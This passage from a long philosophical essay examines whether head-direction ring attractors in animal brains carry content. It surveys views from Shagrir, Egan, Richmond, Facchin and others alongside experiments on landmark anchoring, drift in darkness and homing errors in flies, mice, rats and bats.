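Oron Shagrir's *Structural Representations and the Brain* (2012) bases its argument on a brainstem network that stores eye position. The network resembles a ring attractor, but its stable states form a line, because an eye that keeps moving right never arrives back on the left. To look 10 degrees to the right, the brain sends the eye muscles a brief burst that sets the speed of the movement. The muscles then need a steady signal to keep the eye from sliding back towards the centre. The network produces that signal by summing the bursts, as path integration sums turns. A burst that sets a speed of 200 degrees per second for a twentieth of a second moves the stored eye position by 10 degrees.

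Shagrir argues that the same mathematical relation holds in the eye and in the network. The eye's position is the integral of its velocity (the velocity summed over time), and the network's lasting activity is the integral of its input. According to Bechtel, an important part of the argument is that researchers worked out what the network computes by looking at the relation between the velocity and the position it represents. If so, they needed the contents to identify the computation. The same argument applies to the heading ring, with turning speed in place of eye velocity.

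Artiga thinks someone still has to show that the network would do worse if the match between the relations weakened while each state kept its link to an eye position. Making the network sum badly wouldn't quite show this. The eyes would drift, but the network would also enter the wrong states at the wrong times, so the links would fail along with the relations. Facchin objects instead that Shagrir's similarity holds between a process in the brain and a process outside it. On most accounts, a computation is a process performed on representations, so it cannot itself be a representation.

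### Is content only a gloss?

Egan accepts most of the science in these arguments but denies that content explains anything. In her view, a complete theory of a cognitive capacity specifies the mathematical function a mechanism computes, the structures and steps it uses, and what its states reliably covary with in the animal's normal surroundings. For the ring, these are integration, the recurrent connections with their shifting neurons, and the fact that the bump normally follows the head. They explain why the animal usually gets home and why it sometimes doesn't. "The bump represents north-east" is a gloss that helps readers connect the theory with the ability that interested them.

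Heemskerk (2025), in *Decoding Cognitive Neuroscience*, reconstructs Egan's argument as saying that content fails two conditions for belonging to the theory. Content would have to be essential, so that scientists distinguish internal states partly by their content and a change of content changes the system. It would also have to be naturalistic, meaning that an objective relation fixes it rather than the scientist's convenience. Egan says content fails the first condition because scientists sort states by the function they compute, which can stay the same while the content changes. For example, a ring that summed the turns of a dial would compute the same integral as a ring that sums the turns of a head. Content fails the second, on her account, because any state covaries with many things, and the scientist chooses as its content the one that communicates best.

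Heemskerk accepts both conditions and offers a case that he thinks meets them. In 2017 Chang and Tsao studied face-responsive cells in monkeys. They described each face by 50 numbers, 25 for its shape and 25 for its appearance, such as skin texture and colour. A cell's response depends on the dot product of these numbers with the cell's own 50 weights, which is the sum of each number multiplied by its weight. With only one number of each kind, a face might be (3, 2). A cell with weights (1, 0) would respond with 3, and a cell with weights (0, 1) would respond with 2. Both cells carry out the same operation, but Chang and Tsao distinguish them by what they respond to, which is shape for the first and appearance for the second.

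Egan could reply that the weights are part of the function, so the two cells compute different functions. Heemskerk answers that the cells' responses to features of real faces, not any mathematical principle, determine the weights, and that without those features the numbers would explain nothing about recognising a face. But Egan's theory already includes facts about what a cell's activity correlates with, so this reply is incomplete.

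Heemskerk therefore argues that content is narrower than covariation, because it is limited by what the animal's senses can distinguish and by what later neurons can decode. He imagines a neuron that fires at 50 spikes per second for green and 100 for blue, but whose downstream neurons respond to every rate above 50 as they do to 50. An experimenter could use this neuron to tell the colours apart, but the animal couldn't. These limits are facts about the animal and don't depend on anyone's wish to communicate, so they answer the charge that content is merely convenient. It is less clear that they refute Egan, who could add both limits to her theory as plain causal facts and still decline to call the result content. Heemskerk also acknowledges that Chang and Tsao showed mainly that researchers could reconstruct faces from about 200 cells, and that the hypothesis that the brain decodes them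 in the same way needs more testing.

### Representation as a way of modelling

Richmond argues in *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?* that philosophers were wrong to start by asking what property a state must have to be a representation. He starts with what scientists gain by talking about representations, and answers that it lets them project the structure of one thing onto another. For example, researchers who study the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek device for calculating astronomical relationships, describe its gears in terms of the sun and moon. This tells them which parts of the sky to use as a model of the gears. Richmond says that "the environment models the brain" in the same way when neuroscientists describe a mouse's brain in terms of distances, directions and the shortest way home.

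On this view, nobody needs to find a special relation between the bump and north-east. A history of selection isn't required either, though it makes the strategy more likely to succeed, because animals that evolved to navigate probably have brains whose workings follow the layout of space. Richmond treats misrepresentation as a form of idealisation. Mineralogists call a crystal imperfect when it departs from the pattern that interests them, and neuroscientists call a state a misrepresentation for much the same reason. Neuroscientists can ignore these errors or, if the errors reveal something about the mechanism, include them in the model.

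Richmond denies that this lets scientists attribute any content they like. The activity of cells in the hippocampus correlates both with where a mouse is and with which way it intends to turn. The second correlation arises only because mice tend to move to one side before turning, so the model based on location is better on ordinary scientific grounds. He also insists that the causal claims in such models are true or false. But his account can't provide a sense in which the bump would be wrong about north even if no one ever had a reason to model it. Richmond would say that neuroscientists don't need that extra fact. A philosopher who wants to know whether the animal itself has got something wrong will feel that Richmond has answered a different question.

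Bechtel also starts from scientific practice, but he reads the history of navigation research as showing that neuroscientists are committed to representations. After the discovery of place cells in the 1970s, researchers set out to learn what the cells' activity represents, how the brain constructs it and how the animal uses it. That search led them to head-direction cells and grid cells. Bechtel compares claims about representation to identity claims. In his view, scientists propose such claims early and revise them, and after years of success would find it perverse to retreat to mere correlation. He quotes Ranck, who first reported head-direction cells, warning that a neuron's firing might signal hunger or the level of some substance in the blood. Ranck thought researchers had to trace how signals change between a region's inputs and outputs, not just find what the firing correlates with.

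The history is good evidence that the concept of representation guided the research and wasn't just added once the theory was finished. It is weaker evidence that Egan is wrong, since a concept can guide research well without appearing in the final explanation. Richmond regards Bechtel's account as a complement to his own, because a concept that helps scientists build models will naturally shape their experiments too.

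### Two doubts about structural representation

Shea and Shagrir both use structure to explain representation, and Artiga doubts that it can. Many philosophers count a mechanism as a clear case of representation because it exploits a structural correspondence. Artiga sees a problem whether "exploit" is read loosely or strictly. On the loose reading, the cricket's ear qualifies, and structure no longer separates a map from a simple detector. The strict reading adds other features, such as a component sensitive to relations, several mathematical operations on the states, or use in the absence of the thing represented. Those features might explain by themselves why the mechanism seems representational. They can also occur separately in nature, as in the daily clock, which runs without daylight, so a definition that combines them may not pick out a real kind. Artiga questions whether a correspondence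 makes a state a representation by helping an animal succeed, though he doesn't deny that it helps.

Facchin has a more radical objection, which starts from four conditions in a widely used analysis by Gładziejewski. The internal structure must resemble its target; the resemblance must guide action; it must be able to do so even when the target is not affecting the structure; and the system must be able to detect its own errors. The difficulty for the ring is the first condition. A paper map shows all its towns at once, so the distances between them can mirror real distances, but the ring has only one bump at a time. Its loop is made of states that occur at different moments, and Facchin argues that things that never exist together can't be parts of one object. He concludes that the loop is a scientist's summary of what the neurons can do, not a structure in the head.

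Shea's definition avoids this because it applies to a collection of representations, not a single one. Facchin objects that such a collection is an abstraction, and that abstractions can't be working parts of a mechanism. Another possible reply, in the fly's case, is to appeal to the connections between its compass neurons. The bumps occur one by one, but the connections are all there at once, arranged by the angle between the neurons' preferred directions. Facchin rejects connections as a candidate because networks usually spread many contents over the same ones, but that seems less true of a ring wired for a single variable. However, fixed connections could at most represent how headings are related to one another. Those relations are the same whichever way the fly is facing, so the connections couldn't represent its current heading.

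Facchin also argues that real neurons respond to too many things to be mapped neatly, and cites place cells that respond to odours. This argument is weaker for head-direction cells, whose tuning hardly changed with the rat's location or behaviour in Taube and colleagues' tests.

### One bump at one moment

Suppose an animal is walking in the dark with its head pointing north and its bump at 45 degrees. In familiar light, the bump sits there when the head faces north-east.

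On Shea's theory, this is an error if the animal steers by the angle between its bump and its goal, and if steering this way explains the success that selection or learning has stabilised. The bump then means "north-east" and is wrong by 45 degrees. Shagrir could reach the same verdict from the match between what the network sums and how heading depends on turning. Heemskerk would first ask how finely later neurons can distinguish the bump's positions. If they can distinguish only eight directions, the content is still false, but it is something like "between 22.5 and 67.5 degrees", however precisely an experimenter can decode it.

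Egan would distinguish two ways the bump could have ended up at north-east. If the turning signal exaggerated a turn, the ring still summed its input correctly. If noise pushed the bump along, the ring failed to compute the integral. In both cases, on Egan's view, "the animal thinks it is facing north-east" is a handy way to convey why it walks off in the wrong direction. For Richmond, whether to call the bump a misrepresentation depends on the purpose of the model. Someone explaining how animals get home may leave misrepresentation out, while someone studying drift will want to include it.

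Artiga could agree that the bump represents north-east, but he would suspect that this depends more on its use in the dark than on the order of the ring. Facchin would deny that the bump is a structural representation, since a single bump has no parts related to one another in the way headings are. He allows that its place among the possible bumps might give it a content in some other way. Bechtel would expect researchers to treat "north-east" as a working claim about the mechanism, and to look for the signals that position the bump and the neurons that respond to it.

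## How landmarks fix which way the ring points

A bump at 45 degrees on the ring can mean "north-east" only if something links that position to that direction in the world. The ring's wiring doesn't do this, because adding 70 degrees to every neuron's preferred direction would leave the connection strengths the same. The offset is the fixed angle between the bump's position on the ring and a direction in the world, and anchoring is the process by which landmarks set and maintain it.

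### Sixteen ways to line up the ring

Suppose an imaginary ring has eight positions, numbered 0 to 7, and each stands for a different one of eight compass directions 45 degrees apart. There are 40,320 ways to assign the directions, most of which scramble their order. If neighbouring positions must stand for neighbouring directions, only 8 × 2 = 16 ways remain. Position 0 can take any of the eight directions, position 1 can take the next direction clockwise or anticlockwise, and those two choices determine the other six.

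Number the directions clockwise from north, so that north is 0, north-east is 1 and north-west is 7. If s is the direction that goes with position 0, the sixteen mappings are

f(k) = s + k  and  f(k) = s − k,

where the count returns to 0 after 7.

The turning signal rules out half of the mappings. If a clockwise turn of 45 degrees moves the bump from position k to position k + 1, then f(k + 1) must equal f(k) + 1, because the head has also moved one step clockwise. Only the first kind of mapping fits. (The fly's bump moves the opposite way from the fly, which would select the second kind.) The eight remaining mappings differ only in s, and turning in the dark can't distinguish them because every turn fits all eight equally well.

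A landmark can. If there is a lamp to the north, and the bump is at position 3 when the animal faces it, then f(3) = 0. That makes s equal to 5, and the rest follows:

| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | SW | W | NW | N | NE | E | SE | S |

Newman's problem is that structure alone fits too many things. Here only eight offsets remain possible, but on a real ring the offset can be any angle.

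### Different flies, different offsets

In *Generation of stable heading representations in diverse visual scenes* (2019), Kim, Hermundstad and colleagues showed panoramas made from photographs of a forest and an open space to tethered flying flies. In each scene, the offset between the bump's position in the ellipsoid body and the fly's heading soon became steady. The offset differed between flies in the same scene and between scenes for the same fly, which would not happen if anatomy set it. When a fly saw a scene again after seeing the other, its offset was usually close to its earlier value in that scene.

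The same is true of individual neurons. Fisher, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Sensorimotor experience remaps visual input to a heading-direction network*, located 21 compass neurons on the ring and found no relation between a neuron's place there and the position of the visual cue that affected it most.

Vertebrates show similar variation. Tanaka and Portugues (2026) found that the mapping from landmarks to heading varies between individual larval zebrafish and depends on experience. *Coregistration of heading to visual cues in retrosplenial cortex* reports a similar result in mice after researchers replaced all the visual cues on a chamber's wall. Most of the heading cells in a recording shifted their preferred directions by the same angle, but that angle differed between recordings. The shift changed the ring's offset but preserved the cells' order and spacing, as a ring attractor requires.

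### How the fly learns an offset

Visual information reaches the fly's compass neurons through inhibitory cells called ring neurons, named for the shape of their axons. Each visual ring neuron responds to objects in one part of the visual field, and its axon runs past the input branches of every compass neuron. If it inhibited them all equally, the object's position would not affect the bump. Fisher and colleagues therefore suspected that experience adjusts the strength of these synapses.

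They first recorded the voltage of single compass neurons while a bright bar flashed at random positions around the fly. Randomizing the positions separated the response to the bar from the response to the fly's own turning. In nearly every neuron, the bar caused inhibition at some positions but not at others. In most neurons, this pattern matched the headings at which the neuron was active when the fly steered through a virtual scene.

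Fisher et al. and Kim et al. proposed much the same learning rule to explain the match. When a visual neuron and a compass neuron are active together, the inhibitory synapse between them weakens, and other synapses strengthen to compensate.

On the eight-position ring, this rule creates an offset as the animal turns. At first, the visual neuron for "lamp straight ahead" inhibits all the compass neurons about equally. The animal faces the lamp while its bump happens to be at position 3, so the synapse from that visual neuron onto compass neuron 3 weakens. When the animal turns 45 degrees clockwise, the lamp appears 45 degrees to the left and activates a different visual neuron, while the turning signal moves the bump to position 4. The synapse between those two neurons then weakens. After a full circle, each visual neuron has one weak synapse, one step further round the ring than the last.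 If the bump later slips to position 5 while the animal faces the lamp, the "straight ahead" neuron inhibits compass neuron 5 strongly and compass neuron 3 hardly at all, which pushes the bump back to position 3.

To test the idea, Fisher and colleagues showed flies a scene with two identical bars 180 degrees apart, so the view was the same after a half-turn. The offset flipped between two values about 180 degrees apart. After 20 minutes, the researchers removed one bar. In about half of the 19 flies, the offset kept flipping for several minutes or settled at a new value. Separate recordings showed that some compass neurons' responses to flashes had changed too. Neurons whose activity had hardly varied with heading during training showed almost no change, even though those flies had seen the same two bars. Changing a synapse therefore requires activity in the compass neuron as well as visual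 input from the scene.

A synapse can follow this rule only if the visual neuron's end of it receives a signal about the compass neuron's activity. The preprint *Octopamine instructs head direction plasticity* (Plitt, Turner-Evans and colleagues, 2025) traced that signal to a third group of cells. These cells receive input from the compass neurons and release octopamine, a chemical similar to noradrenaline, onto nearby axons of the visual neurons. In flies whose cells could make little octopamine, the bump still moved when the fly turned, so path integration was largely intact, but the bump followed a visible landmark poorly.

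Plitt and colleagues also tested how long the link lasts. After six minutes of walking in darkness, most flies returned to their old offset when the landmark reappeared, though a few adopted a new one. This counts against the simplest form of Kim and colleagues' rule, in which a synapse strengthens whenever its compass neuron is active and its visual neuron is silent. Under that rule, a walk in the dark would gradually erase the link. The data better fit models in which a visual neuron's synapses can strengthen or weaken only while that neuron is active.

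### Imposing an offset with a laser

In 2019, Kim and colleagues used the laser technique from the 2017 experiment to change how the bump's position corresponded to the visual scene. They placed an artificial bump at eight positions around the ellipsoid body in turn, for about two seconds each, and rotated the scene with it, keeping a constant angle of their choosing between the two. After five minutes, they switched off the stimulation and let the fly steer again.

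The new offset persisted. On average, the shift did not differ significantly from the one the researchers had imposed, either with a natural scene or with a single bright stripe. The procedure failed in darkness and in flies without the light-sensitive channel, so neither moving the bump nor heating the tissue can explain the result.

In the eight-position example, one pairing of a position with a direction fixes the other seven. Kim and colleagues tested something close to this by training only part of the ring. When the artificial bump covered half the circle, 6 of 10 flies adopted the new offset around the whole ring, compared with 7 of 20 when it covered only 60 degrees. The new offset spread because, when a fly turned beyond the trained part, the turning signal kept moving the bump and the learning rule linked what the fly saw there to the bump's new positions. The old mapping still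 competed with the new one, and flies were more likely to adopt the new offset if both the stripe and the bump were inside the trained region when the test began.

In another experiment, the researchers reversed the mapping. For ten minutes, they moved the artificial bump in the opposite direction from the one it would normally take as the scene moved. This is one of the eight mappings that the turning signal should rule out. Afterwards, seeing the scene move could drive the bump backwards around the ring. In the team's simulation, the turning signal eventually restored the normal direction, but the test on real flies lasted only two minutes, probably too short to show whether they would recover. Vision can therefore override the turning signal on handedness, at least for a while. During that time, the two signals conflict whenever the fly turns, whereas different offsets with the normal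 handedness all fit the turning signal equally well.

### Turning the card, turning the floor

In rodent experiments, researchers usually change the landmark rather than manipulate the brain. They take the animal out, move a card on the wall by 90 degrees, put the animal back and measure the cells' preferred directions again. *A Spiking Neural Network Model of Rodent Head Direction* summarises many such studies. In familiar surroundings, the preferred directions usually follow the visual cue even when it conflicts with the animal's sense of its own movement, though some cells do not follow it when the conflict is large.

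Nonvisual landmarks can also fix which way the ring points. Asumbisa, Peyrache and Trenholm (2022), in *Flexible cue anchoring strategies enable stable head direction coding*, recorded from the thalamus of mice with an inherited disease that blinds them by about one month of age. As adults, these mice had head-direction cells with stable preferred directions and sharper tuning than those of sighted mice in the dark. When the researchers rotated the visual cue by 90 degrees, the preferred directions of two example cells in a sighted mouse shifted by 81 and 75 per cent of that angle, compared with 7 and 1 per cent for two cells in a blind mouse.

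Smell appears to have held the blind mice's offset in place. A loudspeaker under the centre of the arena played white noise, which made sounds an unlikely landmark, and shaving the whiskers made little difference. The team had not been cleaning the floor between sessions. When they took the mice out, rotated the dirty floor by 180 degrees and put the mice back, the preferred directions rotated with the floor. After the researchers destroyed the cells in the nose that detect odours, fewer neurons in the thalamus qualified as head-direction cells. Without sight or smell, the relations among the cells survived but their preferred directions drifted.

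The ring can therefore use a card as its landmark in one mouse and a smell on the floor in another. In the fly, according to *A connectome of the Drosophila central complex reveals network motifs*, ring neurons supply the ring with information about visual landmarks, polarised light and wind direction. This variety makes it less plausible that the bump means "the card is to my left". The card, the odour and the wind can all indicate which way the animal is facing.

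### Bats on an island

In the laboratory, head-direction cells follow a cue card when it is rotated. Outdoors at night, the most conspicuous distant objects are the Moon and stars, which move. If the cells followed them in the same way, an animal's compass would turn through the night. Nearby landmarks pose a different problem, because an animal sees different ones as it travels. According to the mosaic hypothesis, the ring takes a new offset in each area, so a cell might fire when the animal faces north by the cliffs but east by the beach. The global compass hypothesis predicts that each cell keeps the same preferred direction everywhere.

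In *Head-direction cells as a neural compass in bats navigating outdoors*, Palgi, Ray and colleagues (2025) tested the two hypotheses on Latham Island, a barren strip about 350 by 250 metres off the coast of Tanzania. Cliffs, boulders and tents hid much of the island from a bat at any moment. The team recorded from six Egyptian fruit bats, each carrying a satellite positioning device and a neural recorder. Of the 406 neurons that met the team's criteria, 97 were head-direction cells.

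The team compared each cell's tuning across different parts of the island. The most informative comparison was between the west and south shores, which run at about 90 degrees to each other. If the nearest stretch of shoreline set the offset, preferred directions should have differed by about 90 degrees, but the median difference was less than 30 degrees. Tuning also stayed stable when the Moon was below the horizon and when clouds covered the Moon and stars, and the team ruled out the Earth's magnetic field as the source.

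Quanta Magazine's *How Animals Build a Sense of Direction* (2026) reports that the cells were only crudely tuned on the first nights and became precise by the fifth or sixth. This slow improvement suggests that the bats were learning the island's layout. The team hypothesizes that the bats anchored their cells to landmarks such as the coastline, the tents and their perches. But the argument for landmarks relies on ruling out other explanations, since the team did not move the landmarks to test whether the cells would follow.

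The results are strong evidence against a mosaic at the scale of this island. They are less informative about journeys of many kilometres, or about animals that have not learned a continuous route between the places they visit.

### Three readings of the bump

Suppose a ring's offset is steady and the bump is at the position for facing the lamp. The bump's content could be read as "facing the lamp", a direction relative to a landmark. It could also be read as a direction in a frame the animal sets up for its surroundings, much as an architect labels one side of a building "plan north" whichever way that side really faces. A third reading is a compass bearing, "facing north", which would be the same direction everywhere.

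The first two readings give different predictions when the animal moves sideways. Suppose that the lamp is 10 metres to the north and the animal walks 10 metres east, so that the lamp is now to the north-west. If the bump means "facing the lamp", it should return to the same position when the head points north-west, but if it means a direction in a frame, it should return there only when the head points north. With a lamp a kilometre away, the same walk changes the lamp's direction by only about half a degree, and with the Sun the change is too small to matter.

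Most of the fly experiments can't distinguish between these readings, because the tethered fly never gets any closer to the scene. Fisher and colleagues deliberately chose cues that stay at a fixed distance, because the visual neurons they studied seem suited to detecting the Sun or Moon. Kim and colleagues' model suggests that the fly's circuit tracks the angle to objects without correcting for changes in the fly's position, so it could be only a "local" compass. In their simulations, however, the bump became attached to distant objects rather than nearby ones, because learning was too slow to keep up with the changing direction of nearby objects as the fly passed them. It is still unclear whether the fly's bump follows a landmark or a frame.

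The evidence from mammals favours the view that landmarks set a common frame of reference for head-direction cells. Taube and colleagues found that each cell preferred the same direction wherever the animal was on the cylinder's floor, and cells in bats behaved in much the same way across an island.

Neither result favors a compass bearing over a local frame. On Latham Island, the recordings would be identical whether the cells carried a true compass bearing or used a frame the bats had learned there. Taking the same bats to a second island could distinguish the two, if the team could follow the same cells. Cells that carried a compass bearing should keep their preferred directions relative to true north, whereas cells that used a local frame could all shift by the same angle, as they did in the mice whose wall cues changed. In Quanta Magazine, the neuroscientist Paul Dudchenko, who took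 no part in the study, calls the system a compass "in an absolute sense" but not a magnetic one. He explains this as staying oriented relative to one's surroundings, which is closer to a frame than to a bearing.

Shea's theory gives a reason to prefer the frame to a compass bearing, because the theory assigns the content that explains the animal's success. To get back to a perch on the same island, the animal needs a direction that stays consistent there, whether or not that direction is north. A compass bearing would explain more only if the animal carried a direction from one place to another and used it successfully.

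### Does an arbitrary offset undermine content?

The bump's position can mean one direction rather than another even if any offset would serve the fly equally well. If an arbitrary origin ruled out meaning, words would have no meaning either. English speakers could have used "north" for south, and French speakers use "nord", but "north" still has a meaning once its use is settled.

Fixing which direction one position on the ring represents fixes all the rest. This makes the ring less arbitrary than a vocabulary, where learning what "dog" means doesn't tell anyone what "cat" means. The ring is more like longitude. If geographers had drawn the zero line through Paris instead of Greenwich, every place's longitude would have changed, but the difference in longitude between Cairo and Delhi would have stayed the same.

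Steering can work entirely with such differences. Let θ be the animal's heading, δ the offset and ψ = θ + δ the position of the bump. If the animal stores a goal direction θ* on the same ring, it stores it as ψ* = θ* + δ. The turn it needs is then

ψ* − ψ = (θ* + δ) − (θ + δ) = θ* − θ,

and the offset cancels out. Flies may steer this way. In experiments by Green and colleagues from 2019, reproduced in ICTS's *How Do Flies Navigate*, walking flies kept a bright bar at an angle that varied from fly to fly, often for minutes at a time. Flies whose compass neurons could not send normal output failed to hold a steady course. Green and colleagues inferred a stored goal from this and related tests, though they had not found the neurons that store it.

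The comparison with words is also weaker because a fly has no community of speakers to set a standard. If one person starts calling cats "dogs", that is a mistake because other speakers use the word differently. Five minutes with a laser can change the offset of a fly's bump, and it is then unclear whether the bump is wrong or has acquired a new meaning.

A stored goal can supply the missing standard. Suppose a fly stores a goal and the offset then shifts by 90 degrees. When the fly turns until its bump matches the goal, it will head 90 degrees away from the direction it stored. The journey fails because the steering relied on an offset that no longer holds, so there is a case for calling the bump's new position an error. If the fly had no stored goal, or stored a new one after the shift, it would steer just as well as before, and nothing in its behaviour would distinguish an error from a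 change of meaning.

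## Drift in darkness and activity in sleep as tests of error

A theory that gives the bump a content has to allow the bump to be wrong, or it runs into the disjunction problem. But it shouldn't count every mismatch between a decoder and a camera as an error. In one experiment with mice in a lit chamber, the decoded heading typically differed from the measured one by about 6 degrees. Some of that gap comes from the recording, which samples only some of the cells and infers their spikes from calcium fluorescence, so the mice weren't necessarily wrong by 6 degrees.

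In darkness and in sleep, the bump can differ from the head's direction by far more than this. An animal in the dark still walks about, so its behaviour can help show whether the bump is in error. This is harder to tell in a sleeping animal, which isn't moving around.

### A stripe that moves and disappears

The 6-degree figure comes from Ajabi, Keinath and colleagues (2023), in *Population dynamics of head-direction neurons during drift and reorientation*. They imaged the thalamus of three mice, following up to 255 cells at once. Each mouse explored a platform 20 cm across inside a cylindrical screen showing a single white vertical stripe. They made the rest of the chamber as circular as possible so that little else could serve as a landmark. They trained a decoder while the stripe was in its original place, then tracked the difference between the decoded and measured heading.

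The stripe went off for two minutes, then came back 90 degrees further round for two minutes, and this cycle repeated four times. Each time the stripe reappeared, the bump rotated to match, passing through all the angles in between. No second bump formed, whereas a laser did create one in the fly. Some rotations took more than 30 seconds, which suggests that smells or the mouse's sense of its own movement were competing with the stripe.

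During the first dark period, the bump drifted to either side of its original alignment. After the stripe had shifted once, the bump tended to drift back towards that alignment in the dark. After three shifts, which total 270 degrees, it tended to drift onwards, since the remaining 90 degrees were then the shorter way back.

How strongly the bump returned to its original alignment in the dark depended on experience. It returned much more strongly when the team had shown the shifted stripe for only 20 seconds than when they had shown it for two minutes. In another test, the stripe circled the mouse for seven minutes at 1.5 or 3 degrees per second, and the bump followed. When the stripe went off, the bump kept rotating in the same direction at a similar speed, then began to settle as it neared its original alignment. The moving stripe had apparently changed how the ring sums its turning signals,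 so drift of this kind isn't just noise.

The bump also changed in size. Ajabi and colleagues measured this with what they call network gain, the total activity of the recorded cells divided by its usual level at the start of the session:

G(t) = Σ_i r_i(t) / ⟨Σ_i r_i⟩_baseline

In the six-neuron ring, a bump at 0 degrees has rates of 60, 30 and 30. If the steady drive falls from 20 to 10, the rates settle at 30, 15 and 15. The gain is then 0.5, and the population vector is half as long but still points to 0 degrees, so the angle alone doesn't show the change. On a plot with heading as the angle and gain as the distance from the centre, the ring becomes a flat band in which the state can move inwards and outwards.

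Gain dipped when the stripe reappeared in a new place, and deeper dips accompanied faster rotations. A model that included gain distinguished fast rotations from slow ones with 71 per cent accuracy. Gain also fell in darkness, but it fell least when the bump was at the position it had held when the mouse faced the stripe. The researchers call this a memory trace of the landmark. They measured the trace relative to the bump's position, so it moves with the bump. If the bump has drifted by 60 degrees, activity is highest when the mouse faces 60 degrees away from where the stripe used to be. After the 20-second exposures, the pattern had extra peaks 90 degrees to either side, as if the ring retained links to several positions of the stripe. The team suggests that the trace helps to steady the ring in the dark, but leaves open whether it guides the animal's movements.

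### A bump 60 degrees out of place

Suppose that a mouse in the dark faces north, and its bump sits where it used to sit when the mouse faced 60 degrees clockwise of north. Write the bump's position as

ψ = θ̂ + δ,

where θ̂ is the heading that the bump stands for and δ is the offset. The recording shows that ψ has moved by 60 degrees while the head has stayed still, but it doesn't show which term on the right has changed.

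If the offset is still what it was in the light, θ̂ is 60 degrees and the bump is wrong. If the offset has also moved by 60 degrees, θ̂ is zero and the bump is right, but relative to a frame that has moved. If nothing fixes the offset while the landmark is gone, θ̂ has no value and the bump has no definite content until the landmark returns.

The results with the stripe don't settle whether the displaced bump was wrong. The bump's return after a 20-second exposure suggests that the old associations survived, as one would expect if the displaced bump was wrong. The weaker return after two minutes suggests that a new frame was beginning to replace the old one. But the return alone doesn't show that there was an error, since a pendulum held to one side also returns to its resting place when released, without having been mistaken about anything.

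As with the fly's stored goal, a moved frame means the bump is not in error only if everything the animal has stored in that frame moves correctly too. Suppose a rat walks one metre north from its refuge in the dark and then wants to go home. Home lies to the south, so the rat needs to turn until its bump reaches the position for 180 degrees. If the bump has drifted clockwise by 60 degrees, it reaches that position when the head points to 120. After walking a metre in that direction, the rat is still a metre from its refuge. If the frame had moved and the stored direction of home had been updated with it, the rat would walk straight home. If the bump had lost its content, or the rat was ignoring it, the size of the drift shouldn't predict where the rat ends up.

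### Homing with a shifted signal

Valerio and Taube (2012), in *Path integration*, tested whether drift in head-direction cells matches a rat's errors in finding its way home. According to a review by Dudchenko, Wood and Smith (2019), *A new perspective on the head direction cell system and spatial behavior*, blindfolded rats left a refuge at the edge of a large circular table, searched for food and carried it back. Valerio and Taube compared each cell's preferred direction during the search with its preferred direction in the refuge just before. The shift between the two correlated strongly with the rat's error on the way home. Taube told the student newspaper The Dartmouth (*Study analyzes brain's navigation capabilities*, 2012) that the cells showed the coming error, and its size, as soon as the rat took its first step.

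*Grid cells accurately track movement during path integration-based navigation* reports that when mice searched for a lever in the dark, the drift that built up in their grid cells' firing predicted which way they headed home. In a similar task, *Hippocampal firing fields anchored to a moving object predict homing direction* reports that homing errors in darkness grew with the length and duration of the search. In the light, where landmarks could correct accumulated errors, homing errors were not significantly related to either.

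These correlations favour the view that the drifted bump is wrong, but a common cause could also explain them. If a rat's balance organs register too small a turn, the error could reach the head-direction cells and, by a separate route, whatever steers the rat. An experiment by van der Meer and colleagues (2010) has the same limitation. They confined rats at the centre of a platform and slowly rotated it by 90 degrees. Both the cells' preferred directions and the rats' choice of nest shifted, but the rotation could have affected each independently.

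Butler and colleagues (2017) used light to silence the nucleus prepositus, a brainstem region that supplies the head-direction circuit. In the dark, this made the cells' preferred directions unstable without affecting how the rats moved. The rats then made homing errors within the range expected from the cells' instability. Dudchenko and colleagues call this evidence indirect because the cell recordings and homing tests were separate, so nobody could match a rat's error on one journey to its cells' drift on that journey. The same brainstem region might also affect steering in other ways. Even so, the experiment makes it much less likely that the link between drift and homing errors is a coincidence.

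Neuroscience News' *Researchers Explore How the Brain Perceives Direction and Location* reports that in Valerio and Taube's experiment, the cells returned to their original preferred directions after a small error. After a large error, their preferred directions shifted permanently, which Taube calls remapping. The same animal can therefore have a bump in the wrong position at one time and a shifted reference frame at another. The rat went the wrong way home when it relied on the bump, but it can navigate correctly with the bump in the same position once it has stored new directions with the new offset.

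Severe disorientation is a better candidate for a loss of content. In *The Neural Correlates of Spatial Disorientation in Head Direction Cells* (2022), Grieves, Shinder and colleagues rotated rats at different speeds. In the conditions that promoted disorientation, the cells kept firing but no longer preferred any direction. A cell's tuning curve goes flat either if the bump has dissolved or if an intact bump is sliding quickly around the ring. The second possibility has some support from Asumbisa and colleagues, who found that the ring stayed intact while its direction drifted in the blind mice that had lost their sense of smell. Still, if a rat stops steering by a bump that moves so unpredictably, there is little reason to say that the bump's position at each moment represents the direction the rat is facing.

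### When rats did not follow their cells

In other experiments, rats chose correctly while their head-direction cells signalled the wrong direction. Golob and colleagues (2001) trained rats to find water in one corner of a square box with a card on one wall, then moved them to a rectangular box where the water had the same relation to the card. The rats went to the correct corner 78 per cent of the time, although the cells' preferred directions changed in 92 per cent of these tests.

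Muir and Taube (2004) led rats to water by an indirect route and then gave them a choice of several paths, one of which went straight there. The rats' head-direction cells kept their alignment with the start of the maze, while their choices varied from trial to trial. Weiss and colleagues (2017) found that rats' individual choices of corner in a rectangular box did not follow the cells, but the rats became more accurate as the number of trials with stable cells grew.

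The rats in Golob's experiment could succeed by looking at the card, which blindfolded rats on a circular table could not do. Dudchenko and colleagues conclude that the traditional head-direction cells matter most for tasks that depend on self-motion. An experiment with upside-down rats supports the idea that the signal matters only for some tasks. Head-direction cells lose their directional firing when a rat hangs upside down, but Gibson, Butler and Taube (2013) found that upside-down rats could still reach an escape hole from two familiar starting points, apparently by habit. The rats failed when they started from a new point.

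So the bump can have content even when an animal ignores it, just as a compass can be wrong while it sits in a hiker's pocket. But these results do weaken the case for treating the bump as the animal's single sense of direction. Dudchenko and colleagues argue that there are at least two kinds of head-direction cell, one driven mainly by self-motion and the other mainly by sensory landmarks. They cite a 2018 study by Kornienko and colleagues in which the lights on the walls of a box alternated between two patterns. Some cells changed their preferred direction with each pattern, while others recorded at the same time did not. If one group of cells misrepresents the rat's heading while another represents it correctly, it may be misleading to ask which way the rat takes itself to be facing.

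Damage to the circuit is hard to interpret for related reasons. Rats with lesions of the dorsal tegmental nucleus, an early stage of the circuit, get worse at homing but still do better than chance. Only about 12 per cent of the neurons there are head-direction cells, and about three-quarters respond to how fast the head is moving, so the impairment may not come from losing head-direction cells. Lesions further along the circuit often have mild or temporary effects, perhaps because other regions hold copies of the signal.

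### Moving the fly's bump

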